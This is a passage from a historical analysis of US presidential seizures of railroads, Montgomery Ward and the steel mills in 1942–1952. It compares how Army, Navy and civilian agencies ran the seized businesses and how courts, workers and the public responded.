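The Army refused to bargain with the unions and told them to deal with the companies. It made one change in pay, in February 1951, when the Secretary of the Army directed the railroads to give road crews another 5 cents an hour and yard crews 12.5 cents. O'Brien and colleagues said this was less than half of what the railroads had already offered and the unions had rejected as too low. When a railroad declined to pay even this, the Secretary did not force it to and suggested more bargaining.

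According to the lawyers, this took away the railroads' reason to compromise. About 150,000 engineers, firemen and conductors kept working at 1948 rates, apart from the small raise, while the railroads earned $1.66 billion after taxes. The unions also said that their strikes never stopped trains carrying troops or war supplies, and that they accepted the government's word on which freight counted as war supplies.

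The unions' best evidence is from March 1952. On March 9 the engineers, firemen and conductors struck the New York Central's lines west of Buffalo and a terminal railroad in St. Louis. L. W. Horning, a New York Central vice president who led the eastern railroads' negotiators, telephoned the union leaders and offered to fly to Cleveland to discuss a much better settlement. On March 11 a federal judge ordered the strikers back to work, and Horning canceled the meeting. This is the unions' version, and one canceled meeting cannot show how the railroads would have bargained without a seizure. Still, it fits the complaint that employers could wait as long as courts stopped strikes. Judges had already issued several such orders during the seizure, and the Army still held the railroads when the brief reached the Supreme Court.

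### Comparing the operators

Five of these cases, all on railroads and city transit, are similar enough to set side by side.

| Seizure | Operating agency | Length of possession | Strikes after the takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toledo, Peoria and Western, 1942 | Office of Defense Transportation | More than three years | Strikers returned to work |
| National railroads, 1943 | Army | Three weeks | Unions postponed their strike |
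| Philadelphia transit, 1944 | Army | About two weeks | Strike went on for three days |
| National railroads, 1946 | Office of Defense Transportation | Just over a week | Strike began six days later |
| National railroads, 1950 | Army | Nearly two years | Several, which judges ordered to end |

The national railroad seizures of 1943 and 1946 offer the closest comparison between the two operators. Roosevelt and Truman took over largely the same companies, each shortly before a strike deadline. The unions held off under the Army in 1943 and struck under the Office of Defense Transportation in 1946. The state of the war explains this difference better than the choice of operator. In 1943 the country was at war, and union leaders risked being blamed for deaths at the front. In 1950, with a smaller war in progress, the Army took over again and the unions struck several times.

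The national seizures also differed little in who ran the trains. The Office of Defense Transportation could not have replaced the managers of the national network, and the Army did not try. The Army put some of them in uniform, which may have helped it coordinate the railroads but cannot have convinced many engineers that their employer had changed.

The small Illinois railroad is better evidence about direct operation. Eastman put a federal manager in charge within a day because he already employed a suitable man, while the War Department needed two months to find a company that could run the S. A. Woods shell plant. The comparison slightly overstates the office's ability, since the railroad was in good order and its strikers were eager to return once McNear was gone. The Army never ran a railroad over its owner's opposition during these years, so nobody can say whether it would have done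 worse.

Soldiers clearly mattered in Philadelphia, where a radio appeal had failed. They protected people who wanted to work and could drive the cars themselves, while threats to strikers' draft status and future jobs discouraged them from holding out. These measures came together, and the strike ended so soon afterward that it is hard to say which had the most effect. Truman's Chicago order shows that a civilian operator could also have called on troops, but only by asking the War Department first. Roosevelt may not have wanted that extra step in a city where production had collapsed and people were being shot.

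Presidents did not assign these disputes to the two agencies at random, and the table cannot correct for that. The Office of Defense Transportation took over a company whose owner refused to arbitrate, while the Army had to deal with a racist strike in a city close to rioting. After 1949 only the Army was available, because the civilian office had closed.

The two agencies' authority overlapped on the Toledo, Peoria and Western, but this did not visibly affect the trains. Roosevelt's order of December 27, 1943, covered the railroad along with the rest, but the Office of Defense Transportation kept running it during the three weeks of Army possession and afterwards. McNear's company sued the office's agents, and in May 1945 a federal court found that the 1943 order had ended the office's presidential authority to run the railroad. *Executive Order 9572* (Truman, 1945) therefore ratified everything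 the office had done there since March 1942 and ordered it to carry on.

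## Montgomery Ward, run by Commerce and then by the Army

The Commerce Department seized Montgomery Ward in April 1944, and the Army seized it eight months later. Both times, the company had the same chairman, who was refusing the same kind of union contract. The two seizures therefore allow a more direct comparison of civilian and military operators than any others.

### The company and its chairman

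Montgomery Ward, the second-largest mail-order business in the country, had more than 600 stores, about 70,000 employees and nearly $600 million in sales in the year to January 1944. Its catalogue listed 130,000 items, from groceries to farm machinery. According to Waxman and Weitzman, American farmers bought about a fifth of their manufactured goods from it. But its three factories made less than 2 percent of what it sold, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit noted when it ruled on the second seizure.

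It was therefore debatable whether the company mattered to the war, and its managers argued both positions. They filed 35,466 applications for priority in buying scarce goods, claiming that the war effort needed the merchandise. When the War Labor Board ruled against them, their lawyers replied that the company's main business had nothing to do with the war and that the board had no jurisdiction.

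Sewell Avery, the chairman, detested unions and the New Deal. In his radio broadcast *Montgomery Ward Case*, future vice president Hubert Humphrey (1944) listed Avery's earlier fights with the government. The National Labor Relations Board and a federal court had made the company reinstate workers fired for union activity, and courts had twice ordered it to obey price controls. Humphrey sided with the administration, but his main examples were official rulings.

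A CIO union won the right to represent the Chicago mail-order and warehouse workers in February 1942. The War Labor Board ordered a contract with maintenance of membership, which Avery called a closed shop in disguise, according to Time. He signed in December, after Roosevelt personally ordered him to, and spent about $400,000 on newspaper advertisements saying he had signed under duress.

When the one-year contract expired, Avery refused to renew it, saying that the union no longer had a majority. The board told him to extend it until the workers could vote, but he refused again. Roosevelt later stressed to reporters that the board's industry members had joined in that order.

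On April 12, 1944, about 4,500 of the 5,500 eligible workers in Chicago went on strike. Teamsters stopped collecting and delivering the company's goods, and the Post Office withdrew 30 clerks who had no parcels to handle. On April 23 Roosevelt telegraphed both sides, asking them to accept the board's order until an election. The union sent its members back to work, but the company refused on April 25. The strike was over before the government moved in, which may explain why Frankfurter recorded no stoppage.

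### The Commerce Department in Chicago, April and May 1944

Stimson had pleaded with Roosevelt not to turn soldiers into store clerks, and he got part of what he wanted. *Executive Order 9438* (Roosevelt, 1944), issued on April 25, gave the company's Chicago properties to the Secretary of Commerce but required the Secretary of War to help whenever Commerce asked.

The order required Commerce to apply the board's directives and left out the usual promise to let managers keep running the business. It covered only Chicago, where the company had its head office, a mail-order house, a store and a warehouse. Roosevelt cited the Constitution and the laws in general as his authority, without naming a statute.

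Biddle had supplied the legal argument three days earlier. According to Waxman and Weitzman's summary, his opinion pointed out that the company made some aircraft parts, that farmers depended on its supplies, and that it had received priority ratings by claiming to be essential. He also warned that the Chicago strike could spread. He did not closely examine the wording of the 1943 Act, and he based his broader claim of constitutional power on the idea that a modern war depended on a stable civilian economy. The government published the opinion on the day of the seizure, and Truman administration lawyers reused its argument in the 1952 steel case.

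Wayne Chatfield Taylor, the Under Secretary of Commerce, went to see Avery on the morning of April 26. The Charlotte News ran a photograph of the two men shaking hands, according to *Thursday, April 27, 1944*, a web page about that day's edition. But Avery refused to hand over the company, and a U.S. marshal arrived with eight deputies, followed by almost four dozen soldiers.

Biddle flew to Chicago and met Taylor in Avery's office the next day. By Biddle's account, Avery refused to ask his staff to cooperate and said he would tell them not to. Avery then refused to get up from his chair. Waxman and Weitzman write that Biddle ordered the soldiers to remove him, while Biddle told reporters that Taylor had given the order on his advice. In both accounts, the Attorney General was directing a Commerce Department operation. Avery yelled "To hell with the government!" at Biddle, according to *Defiance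 and Consequences* (2018), an article from the University of Wyoming's American Heritage Center. Two soldiers then carried Avery out of the building.

A photographer took a picture of Avery, who was nearly 70, sitting in the soldiers' arms with his own arms folded, and newspapers across the country put it on their front pages. The Wilmington Morning Star (1944), in North Carolina, ran it under the headline "Troops Carry Avery From Ward Store" beside news of two congressional inquiries. Roosevelt had chosen a civilian department rather than the Army to run the store, but the public saw soldiers evicting an elderly businessman from his own office.

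On April 28 a Democratic senator asked on the Senate floor whether Biddle wanted to be "an American Himmler". On May 5 the House voted 300 to 60 to set up a seven-member committee to decide whether Roosevelt had exceeded his authority, and a Senate subcommittee held its own inquiry. The next day Gallup published a poll in which about 60 percent of Americans called the seizure a mistake. That figure does not separate people who disliked the use of soldiers from those who thought the government should not have seized a store. The House committee's majority later avoided the question of the president's constitutional powers, while the Senate subcommittee issued a scathing report.

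Avery meanwhile went on managing most of the company by telephone. The government had asked a federal judge to order him and his officers not to interfere. According to Humphrey, the judge was due to rule on Tuesday, May 9, the day of the workers' election. The union won by a substantial majority, the government left at once, and the judge dismissed the suit because the seizure had ended. The administration had a reason to leave because it had gotten the election it wanted, but leaving also let it avoid a possible defeat in court.

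Avery still would not extend the old contract. New talks broke down over maintenance of membership, the deduction of union dues from pay, and other terms that the company had accepted in 1942 only under protest.

### The Army takes over, December 1944

The Army was already running one of Avery's factories, the Hummer plant in Springfield, Illinois, which made carburetors, propellers and gun mounts for military aircraft. It had taken over the plant on May 21, less than two weeks after Commerce left Chicago.

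The dispute had spread well beyond Chicago. The board had issued orders on wages, seniority and arbitration for stores in several cities, and the company had refused to comply. On December 9 workers at its Detroit-area stores walked out, and 200 local unions pledged support. Gangs broke into the stores three times, overturning counters and trampling goods. The board referred the dispute to Roosevelt on December 20.

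The administration worried most about the board. By late October 1944 the board and its branches had handled about 362,000 cases and sent only 31 disputes to the president. William Davis, its chairman, said the system could not survive open defiance by a company of this size. In his *Statement on the Seizure of Montgomery Ward Co. Properties*, Roosevelt (1944) gave a more immediate reason for the seizure, that workers in Detroit's war plants might strike in sympathy. He condemned "strikes by employers against their Government" as firmly as strikes by workers.

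The War Department objected to running a mail-order business, but the White House overruled it, pointing to Commerce's failure in the spring. This time Roosevelt cited the 1943 Act by name. His order covered properties in Chicago, the Detroit area, St. Paul, Denver, Portland, San Rafael in California and Jamaica in New York City.

On December 28 Major General Joseph Byron arrived in Chicago and asked to see Avery. Time's *The Army's Here Again* reports that Avery called the order illegal and refused to leave. Byron let him stay at his desk and moved into the office next door. For a day the general and his staff made their calls from a pay telephone down the hall while Signal Corps technicians installed a switchboard. They turned the company auditorium into an office for clerks and advisers and piled its contents, including a piano, on the stage.

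Company officials would not hand over the books, but Byron's officers found them. Avery told reporters, "I am still running this place." Soldiers did not carry him out a second time, but by the end of the week he had no work to do and spent his days with the company's lawyers.

The Army was tougher on the people below him. It dismissed store managers and senior supervisors who would not cooperate, including a Detroit-area manager who refused to stay on under the government. It also took over several establishments outside the dispute because the seized stores could not operate without them. In Detroit, union members took down a 19-day-old picket line and marched away waving flags. Their union had wanted the government to step in, so their return is weak evidence of the Army's skill.

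Even with soldiers in the building, the managers did not become cooperative. Fairchild and Grossman write that officers had to police constantly the rules they had set for the company's supervisors. Two of the disputes they dealt with show how slowly ordinary questions moved:

- The company had banned all union activity on its premises and would not let unions use its bulletin boards. The Army asked the National Labor Relations Board whether this was legal and put the answer into effect at once.
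- Unions wanted to know individual workers' wage rates so that they could challenge unfair ones. The Army asked three agencies. The National Labor Relations Board said that the law did not require the company to provide the rates, the Justice Department said that providing them would not change the terms of employment, and the War Labor Board called it good practice. The Army then gave the unions the figures.

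### The courts and the union's terms

The Army controlled the stores within days, but the workers waited months for what the board had awarded them. The board's orders gave retroactive raises to 17 percent of the company's employees, and in Detroit alone the back pay was about $500,000 for 2,200 people. The orders also required a contract with maintenance of membership.

The government had gone to court on the day of the takeover, asking a federal judge to declare the seizure lawful. The Army then did very little about membership and the union's other main demands because it feared harming the case. The company's lawyers were arguing that Roosevelt had seized the stores to enforce orders that were only advisory, and the Army might have seemed to prove their point if it had quickly enforced them.

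On January 27, 1945, Judge Sullivan of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled against the government. The 1943 Act let the president seize facilities equipped for "manufacture, production, or mining", and Sullivan found no dictionary in which production included selling goods at retail. He thought Congress would have said so if it had meant to cover stores. He also rejected the constitutional argument, writing that a president might take a particular railroad when troops had to move, but not a retailer far from any battlefield because a labor dispute might someday delay its deliveries. He ruled "with considerable reluctance" and urged both sides to follow the board's advice for the rest of the war.

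He also suspended his judgment while the government appealed. The Army kept the stores but had to leave conditions as they were, which blocked progress on a labor agreement. In March the Supreme Court declined to take the case before the appeals court ruled. The workers, who had expected the Army to bring their raises, grew bitter.

The appeals court reversed Sullivan in June by two votes to one. Judge Evans borrowed a definition from the Fair Labor Standards Act, the 1938 wage and hour law, in which "produced" included goods that workers had merely "handled". He also quoted the company's own applications for scarce goods, including one that said its paint brushes served war industries. Even children collecting waste paper, he wrote, were engaged in production. Because he found the seizure lawful under the War Labor Disputes Act, he did not decide whether the president could have acted without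 it. His reading was strained, since almost any business would qualify, but it gave the Army the legal right to carry out the board's orders.

Progress was still slow because nobody had settled the status of the company's revenues. The Army probably had to know whose money it would use before it could pay the raises. When Japan surrendered in August, the War Department asked to leave immediately. The Labor Department and the Attorney General objected, and the Army stayed until October. By then it had put most of the union's demands into effect.

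The government returned the properties at 11:59 p.m. on October 18, 1945, the day before its reply was due in the Supreme Court. On November 5, in *Montgomery Ward & Co. v. United States*, the Court set aside the appeals court's judgment and sent the case back for dismissal as moot, so Avery never got the final ruling he had wanted on the president's powers.

### Was a civilian operator the problem?

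The two seizures differed in much more than the operator, but officials who wanted the Army to run the company in December treated the spring seizure as a fair test of a civilian department.

| | Commerce Department | Army |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | April to May 1944 | December 1944 to October 1945 |
| Length of possession | Less than two weeks | Nearly ten months |
| Places seized | Chicago | Chicago, the Detroit area and five other places |
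| Strike at the time | Over in Chicago | Under way in Detroit |
| Authority cited | Constitution and laws in general | 1943 Act and the draft law it amended |
| Avery | Soldiers carried him out | Stayed at his desk without work |
| Presidential election | Six months ahead | Seven weeks past |

How long each agency held the company may have mattered most. Two weeks after arriving, the Army had the records and had begun removing managers, but it had given the union almost nothing. If Roosevelt had withdrawn the Army then, the workers would have been little better off than they were in May. Commerce had at least held the company while the government ran the election that the board had ordered.

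The number of places seized is a weaker explanation. Commerce had no authority outside Chicago, so Avery could still telephone managers elsewhere, whom Taylor could not dismiss. But even in December the Army held only a small share of the company's 600-odd stores. Byron gained control mainly by taking over the records and daily decisions at headquarters, which Roosevelt's April order had also given Commerce the power to do.

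The Army did know better how to use such power. It had been taking over defiant companies since 1941 and had dismissed owners at S. A. Woods, while Frankfurter's list shows no earlier labor seizure by the Commerce Department. But Taylor also had little time to plan, since he arrived the morning after Roosevelt signed the order, and the Army could learn from the spring's mistakes. Civilians could have left Avery in his chair as the Army did, and Biddle, who had pressed for his removal, was a civilian lawyer from outside Commerce.

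Politics also favored the second attempt. In the spring, Roosevelt faced an election and two hostile inquiries, and the strike had already ended. By December he had won a fourth term, heavy fighting was under way in Europe, and strikers were picketing stores in the center of war production. He could therefore let the Army stay while the administration waited for the appeals court to rule.

The Army's clearest advantage was its staff. It could order officers, clerks and technicians to seven cities within a few days, whereas Taylor had to rely on a marshal, some deputies and borrowed soldiers. A civilian department could borrow staff too. Roosevelt's April order entitled Commerce to whatever help it needed from the War Department, and newspapers reported that two soldiers had carried the company's chairman out of the building. In 1946, naval officers helped Interior run the coal mines.

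## The Commerce Department and the steel mills, 1952

On April 8, 1952, while American troops were fighting in Korea, Truman ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Army already held the national railroads, and Commerce's only earlier labor seizure, at Montgomery Ward, had lasted less than two weeks. The steel seizure ended on June 2, when the Supreme Court ruled that Truman had no power to take the mills.

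### A dispute about prices

The United Steelworkers' contracts expired at the end of 1951. The union put off a strike while the Wage Stabilization Board, which ruled on wages under the Korean War's economic controls, studied the dispute. On March 20 the board recommended an immediate raise of 12.5 cents an hour and a union shop. All the recommended wage increases and benefits together came to about 26 cents an hour. The union accepted. The companies would not pay unless they could charge about $7 more for a ton of steel, and the Office of Price Stabilization refused to allow it.

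According to *The 1952 Steel Seizure Revisited* (Hah and Lindquist, 1975), the wage and price agencies deliberately avoided consulting each other because officials feared that employers and unions would collude to get wage and price increases at once. Charles E. Wilson, the head of the mobilization program, tried to settle the dispute by offering the companies $5.50. Ellis Arnall, the price chief, would not cooperate without instructions directly from Truman. Truman sided with Arnall, and Wilson resigned. On April 3 Arnall offered $4.50, but the companies held out for more.

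Any department that took over the mills might change what steelworkers earned, but not what the companies could charge. In *A View from the Inside*, his recollections as a White House lawyer, Kayle (2003) reports a union lawyer's view that the fight was about the price of steel and was not basically a labor dispute.

### Why Truman chose Commerce

Hah and Lindquist explain in detail why Truman seized the mills, but not why he put Sawyer in charge of them. Kayle does not explain that choice either, nor does another former aide, Hechler (2003), in *Presidential Power and Truman's Seizure of the Steel Mills*. Sawyer's memoir and Maeva Marcus's *Truman and the Steel Seizure Case* are the most likely places to find a documented reason. Without one, Truman's reason has to be inferred from the circumstances.

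Soldiers would have had little to do at the mills, because the union had postponed its strike for 99 days and its members stayed at work when the government took over, while the companies planned to fight the seizure in court. Sawyer also spoke for business in the cabinet, so Truman may have hoped that the owners would accept him more easily than a general or the Secretary of Labor.

The Defense Department was closer to the planning than Commerce was. When the White House began to review its options on April 3, it called in officials from Defense, Justice and the Atomic Energy Commission. Hah and Lindquist mention nobody from Commerce. But Robert Lovett, the Secretary of Defense, was not pressing for a seizure. On the afternoon of April 8, he and a few others raised the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, under which a court could have barred a strike for 80 days. They dropped the subject because they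 gathered that Truman had already decided. The steelworkers had seen how Army control had affected the railroad unions, whose members were still working at close to 1948 wage rates.

Under his view of presidential power, Truman could have given the mills to any department, military or civilian. Hechler writes that Truman shared Theodore Roosevelt's belief that a president may do whatever the Constitution and Congress have not forbidden. Truman's order cited the Constitution and the laws in general, as well as his position as commander in chief.

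Commerce also needed steel for its own programs. In an affidavit in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Transcript of Record* (1952), Sawyer estimated that a 30-day strike would deprive the highway program of 2,950 miles of road and 196,000 feet of bridges. He added that a shutdown would delay 39 merchant ships and 127 airport projects. These programs gave him a reason to keep the mills open, but they had not given him experience in running steel mills.

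### Company presidents as the government's managers

Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer took possession of the steel mills at midnight. Truman's order listed 85 companies, many of them subsidiaries, although according to a Truman Library photograph caption, Sawyer signed orders to 74. Sawyer appointed each company's president "Operating Manager for the United States" and told him to fly the American flag. John W. Davis, who argued the companies' case in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), told the justices he did not suppose the flag seriously impaired anybody's rights.

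Unless Sawyer directed otherwise, the managers would go on collecting and spending money in their companies' names, and the companies could still pay dividends. Government operation was thus almost purely nominal. Benjamin Fairless, the president of U.S. Steel, replied that he would serve under protest and that his company would go to court, and the other presidents replied similarly. Sawyer never faced an owner who refused to leave his chair, as Sewell Avery had.

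Several companies sued on April 9, and a judge refused that day to halt the seizure. In its complaint, Youngstown Sheet and Tube said Sawyer would gain access to its trade secrets and its customers' confidential information, and would take over its right to bargain with its workers. Both objections followed from the powers Truman had given Sawyer, so neither depended on his having done anything yet.

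Choosing a civilian agency over the military did not win over the public. In his broadcast on April 8, Truman spoke briefly about Korea and spent most of his time attacking the steel companies. Hah and Lindquist think listeners saw him as meddling in an industrial dispute. Many newspapers, business groups and Republicans in Congress condemned the seizure, and one steel executive called it the payment of a "political debt to labor".

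### The wage increase that Sawyer did not want to order

Truman's order let Sawyer set wages himself, and the White House wanted him to give the steelworkers part of the recommended raise, hoping this would push both sides to settle. Sawyer refused and threatened to resign. He gave in after three weeks of pressure, on condition that the public record showed his department acting on other people's orders. On April 23 he wrote to Roger Putnam, whose agency oversaw the wage and price controllers, to confirm that Putnam would draft the recommendations in a form Sawyer could issue.

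Time described Sawyer as singing "words & music" that the government's wage and price officials had composed. Sawyer told a television audience that he hoped to return the mills soon.

The companies feared the raise more than anything else Sawyer might do. Davis said the full package would cost U.S. Steel more than $100 million in 1952. Youngstown's director of industrial relations swore that the workers would pocket Sawyer's raise without giving up any of their other demands, and that no company could take it back. The companies offered to withdraw their request for an injunction if the government promised not to raise wages. Holmes Baldridge, the Justice Department lawyer arguing the case, could not reach anyone at the White House who would discuss the offer, so he turned it down.

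Baldridge also told Judge David Pine that the courts could not restrain the president in an emergency, and that only voters, or Congress through impeachment, could. On April 30 Pine ordered Sawyer to give up the mills. The steelworkers walked out when Pine ruled against the government, but the Court of Appeals suspended his order the day he issued it, and the union soon sent its members back. The workers had walked out because they thought the seizure was over, so the brief strike did not test Sawyer's authority over them.

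The appeals judges voted five to four against barring Sawyer from changing wages in the meantime. Truman then brought the two sides to the White House. By Kayle's account, he told them that Sawyer was about to make changes that neither would like. They began to bargain, and the union's counsel had a colleague start drafting a settlement. On May 3 the negotiators learned that the Supreme Court had agreed to hear the case and had barred any change in the terms of employment until it ruled. The companies no longer had a reason to hurry, and the talks stopped.

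Kayle was writing half a century later and relied on a union lawyer, and both witnesses had been on the side that favored the raise. They may have overestimated how close the parties were, since the price of steel was still in dispute. But their account fits the position the companies took in court, where the companies were willing to accept the seizure if wages did not change. The threat to raise wages was Sawyer's only real power over the owners, and he had not wanted to use it.

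### The long strike

Six of the nine justices ruled against Truman on June 2. The government returned the mills, and more than 600,000 steelworkers walked out, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *American Hitler* (2022). Truman again decided against using the Taft-Hartley Act. The strike lasted 53 days.

On July 20 Lovett announced that defense stocks were dangerously low. Supplies of some essential items had fallen below what the armed forces needed for 90 days. Truman called both sides to the White House on July 24, and they settled that afternoon on wage terms close to those the board had recommended in March. The companies also got a price increase well above what Arnall's rules allowed, and he resigned a few weeks later. Sawyer could not have made this settlement, because he had no authority over prices.

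Writers disagree about how much damage the strike did. The Saturday Evening Post says that steel made before the strike met demand until the mills reopened, while *The Steel Case*, a law-journal article, describes a serious cut in munitions production. Lovett later said that the country had been "living on our seed corn" and would have been caught short if the war had spread. The strike plainly used up a safety margin. Truman's lawyers had told the courts in April that even a brief stoppage would endanger the nation, but the country got through seven weeks. That suggests Truman could have let a strike begin while he asked Congress for the power to seize the mills, although Congress might well have refused.

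### The ruling and the operator

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the seizure but did not object to Sawyer as an operator. Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, held that a president's power to seize property had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. The government had cited cases upholding the broad powers of military commanders in a theater of war. Black replied that seizing property to settle a labor dispute was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities".

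Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a concurring opinion that the title of commander in chief of the Army and Navy did not make the president commander in chief of the country and its industries. He thought it especially dangerous to let presidents gain power over domestic affairs by sending troops to fight abroad, which they could do largely on their own. As attorney general in 1941, Jackson had defended the Army's seizure of North American Aviation. He now distinguished that case, partly because North American had been under contract to supply the government, a reason that did not depend on the Army's having run the plant.

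The government's legal position had been much stronger in 1944, when the War Labor Disputes Act was in force. Judges had doubted that the Act covered Montgomery Ward, but it clearly covered steel mills. Had it still been in force in 1952, Truman would very probably have won in court, whichever department he chose to run the mills.

A seizure under the Act would have been more limited, however. As Davis told the justices, Sawyer could not have raised wages on his own authority and would have had to return the mills within a fixed time.

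While debating the Taft-Hartley Act in 1947, Congress rejected an amendment that would have authorized seizures in emergencies. It chose mediation, boards of inquiry and temporary injunctions instead. Black treated the rejection as evidence that Congress had refused the power Truman claimed.

### Would the Army have strengthened the case?

Truman's stated reason for the seizure was military: he said in his broadcast that a shutdown would halt production of shells and bombs for the soldiers in Korea (Truman Library, 1952). Much of Sawyer's sworn statement, however, concerned civilian matters, including a shortage of cutting edges for road graders, a delayed expressway in Chicago, and the needs of planes used for crop dusting. Putting a general or Lovett in charge of the mills would have made the connection with the war more obvious.

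Although a civilian department ran the mills, the courts had evidence of the military need for steel. The government submitted several affidavits, including ones from Sawyer and from Gordon Dean, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Justice Black objected that Congress had not authorized the president to seize the mills, though he did not deny that the country needed steel. Putting an Army officer in charge would not have supplied that authorization.

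Wartime judges had deferred to military operators, as in the Ken-Rad case, but those judges had a statute to rely on. The Army held the railroads in 1952 under the 1916 transport law, which did not cover steel mills.

An Army operator might have made the government's position worse. Truman's order gave Sawyer the power to set wages for hundreds of thousands of civilians, and Black considered making such rules the work of a legislature. If a general had set the wages, Black and Jackson would have had a clearer example of military power over domestic industry. The companies' lawyers would also have had a stronger argument to make to the public, which already disliked the seizure.

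The Defense Department could have helped more by ordering steel than by running the mills. Section 18 of the 1948 draft law let the president order materials for the armed forces and seize any plant that failed to supply them. The Justice Department advised that drawing up and serving the orders would take weeks, but the White House had left itself five days. Youngstown pointed out in its complaint that it had received no such order. Justice Tom Clark, Truman's former attorney general, voted against him because he had not followed the procedures Congress had laid down, including those in the 1948 law.

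If Lovett's department had started serving orders under the 1948 law in March, when the companies rejected the board's terms, the seizure would have had a statute behind it, and Commerce might have been able to run the mills as well as the Army. Truman might also have won Clark's vote, though he would still have needed one more. But Davis argued that the law had nothing to do with labor disputes, and a company could have answered that it was willing to fill an order but had no workers.

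The Army's practice of leaving wages unchanged at seized plants might have helped the government in court more than the Army's name. The steel companies had offered to drop their request for an injunction in return for nearly the same policy. Had the government accepted, Pine might never have ruled on the president's powers, and the mills could have stayed under federal control for longer. But the steelworkers had been waiting for a raise since December, and with wages frozen, they might have struck against the government, as the railroad crews had.

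## Why presidents chose each agency and how the choices turned out

Roosevelt and Truman explained in their orders why they were seizing a business, but hardly ever why they wanted a particular department to run it. The clearest exception is the second seizure of Montgomery Ward, when officials argued that the Commerce Department's failure left the Army as the only choice. For the other cases, the best evidence of the president's reasons is usually what each department was already doing at the time.

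### Reasons for the choice

In the early seizures, the president usually picked the company's main customer to run it. The Army was buying planes from North American and parts from Air Associates, and the Navy was buying ships from Federal Shipbuilding and aircraft from Brewster. A customer already had contracts with the company and could help a weak supplier, as the Army did when it paid Air Associates in advance. This reason applied less often once Roosevelt began seizing companies to enforce War Labor Board orders, because some of them made goods the Army did not need, such as pocketbook leather in Salem and luxury cloth in Fall River.

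In coal and transport, presidents generally chose the civilian office that already supervised the industry. The Interior Department inspected mines and controlled wartime coal supplies, and the Office of Defense Transportation directed traffic on the railroads and highways. Truman gave several oil plants to the Petroleum Administrator in 1945 for the same reason, but that October he sent the Navy to the refineries instead.

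The Army could also use force. At North American and Air Associates the police had lost control of the streets, and in Philadelphia the transit strike had set off racial violence. Presidents had used soldiers in labor disputes for decades. The official Army history *The Role of Federal Military Forces in Domestic Disorders, 1877-1945* (1997) begins with the railroad strike of 1877 and describes how national leaders came to call on the Army "as a first, not last, resort".

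The Army had administrators as well as soldiers. Major General R. W. Stephens, its chief of military history, wrote in the foreword to Fairchild and Grossman that the War Department and the Army were "incomparably more efficient for getting things done" than any other organization the president had. He was praising his own service, but it did have early experience in industrial planning. In 1920 Congress made the War Department responsible for planning how industry would supply a war, and in 1924 the department opened the Army Industrial College to train officers for this work. For some time it was practically the only federal agency doing such planning. Its early plans barely covered labor, however, and the planners insisted on a hands-off policy toward the railroads, which the Army later had to take over three times.

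The law sometimes limited the president's choice of agency. When Truman seized the railroads in 1948 and 1950, he relied on the 1916 transport law, which authorized seizure through the Secretary of War.

Presidents gave much less weight to a department's own wishes. The War Department tried to stay out of the Salem, Fall River and Montgomery Ward seizures, and the White House agreed only once, in April 1944.

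### The agencies side by side

The table compares the five agencies whose seizures are best documented. The evidence is weakest in the column on the public, which relies on what newspapers and politicians said at the time, apart from the 1944 Gallup poll on Montgomery Ward.

| Agency | Reason chosen | Expertise | Operation | Owners | Workers | Public | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
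| Army | Customer, force, staff, 1916 law | Weapons buying, labor rules; borrowed railroad executives | Mostly nominal; direct at defiant firms | Usually cooperated; a few fought it in court | Welcomed it against defiant employers; resented it on railroads | Some alarm when it forced out managers | Two days to three years | Production usually resumed; many disputes outlasted it |
| Navy | Customer | Strong in ships, weak in refineries | Direct at shipyards; nominal at machine shops | Kearny's president offered his yard | Cheered at Kearny; refused overtime in San Francisco | New Jersey's governor objected | One month to the end of the war | Good at shipyards; Brewster kept failing |
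| Interior | Already supervised coal | Strong on mines and safety | Nominal | Opposed the 1946 contract | Struck repeatedly, but liked the 1946 contract | Little direct evidence | Up to 13 months | Coal flowed after concessions; safety rules went unenforced |
| Office of Defense Transportation | Already supervised transport | Strong | Direct on one small railroad; nominal on the national network | One railroad sued; truckers claimed losses | Returned on the small railroad; struck nationally in 1946 | Little direct evidence | About a week to three years | Small railroad ran; Truman had to end the 1946 strike |
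| Commerce | War Department objected to Montgomery Ward; no stated reason for steel | Little | Tried direct at Montgomery Ward; nominal in steel | Fought it both times | Mostly favorable | Hostile both times | Two weeks; eight weeks | Union election at Montgomery Ward; defeat in court over steel |

### Did soldiers get people back to work?

The case for using soldiers was strongest at North American and in Philadelphia. In both, some employees wanted to work and soldiers could protect them. In Philadelphia, soldiers could also drive the trolleys. In the coal seizures, soldiers had no willing workers to protect and could not mine the coal themselves.

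Strikers also returned to many businesses where no soldiers appeared. The Kearny shipyard workers went back to work under an unarmed admiral, and the Toledo, Peoria and Western's train crews under a civilian railroad man. Their union ordered 43,000 oil workers back to work under the Navy. All these workers had won something or expected to. But the railroad unions struck several times between 1950 and 1952 while the Army nominally held the railroads.

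Seizure's overall record of ending strikes is weaker than its reputation. Witte found that wartime strikers almost always went back to work, but he added, in a passage quoted by Willcox and Landis, that no law compelled them to and that it was often doubtful "up to the last minute" whether seizure would work. Justice Frankfurter's list includes 51 seizures that involved a stoppage, and in twelve of them, almost one in four, the stoppage continued under government possession. A lawyer arguing for the government said, in a court record hosted by Lone Dissent, that there had already been three wildcat strikes (strikes without the union's approval) even at the steel mills since their seizure began.

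The Army also threatened strikers with the draft in Philadelphia. The government made a similar threat to the whole workforce in December 1944, when James Byrnes, the head of war mobilization, called for the induction of men under 38 who left essential jobs without permission. According to Fairchild and Grossman, the Army took in more than 12,000 men, few of them fit to fight, and the program seems to have accomplished little. A journalist estimated that 300,000 workers left the most important war jobs in the first two months of 1945 to look for peacetime work. The Philadelphia threat, made to a few thousand strikers with a deadline the next day, was probably more effective because each striker knew that the Army was watching.

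The War Labor Board could impose other penalties without soldiers. At the Navy's request, it canceled some of the privileges that a San Francisco machinists' union had enjoyed under its expired contract. For the Western Electric plant in Baltimore, Willcox and Landis note, Roosevelt authorized the Secretary of War to ask the board to suspend an employee association's benefits until the association complied. Because the board was separate from the military, a civilian operator could have requested these penalties just as easily.

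### Were civilians more legitimate?

Of all these seizures, the public seems to have reacted worst to the two run by the Commerce Department. Yet the War Department itself had argued that civilians should run civilian businesses, and the Army's 1997 history calls the Army's domestic operations "often unpopular".

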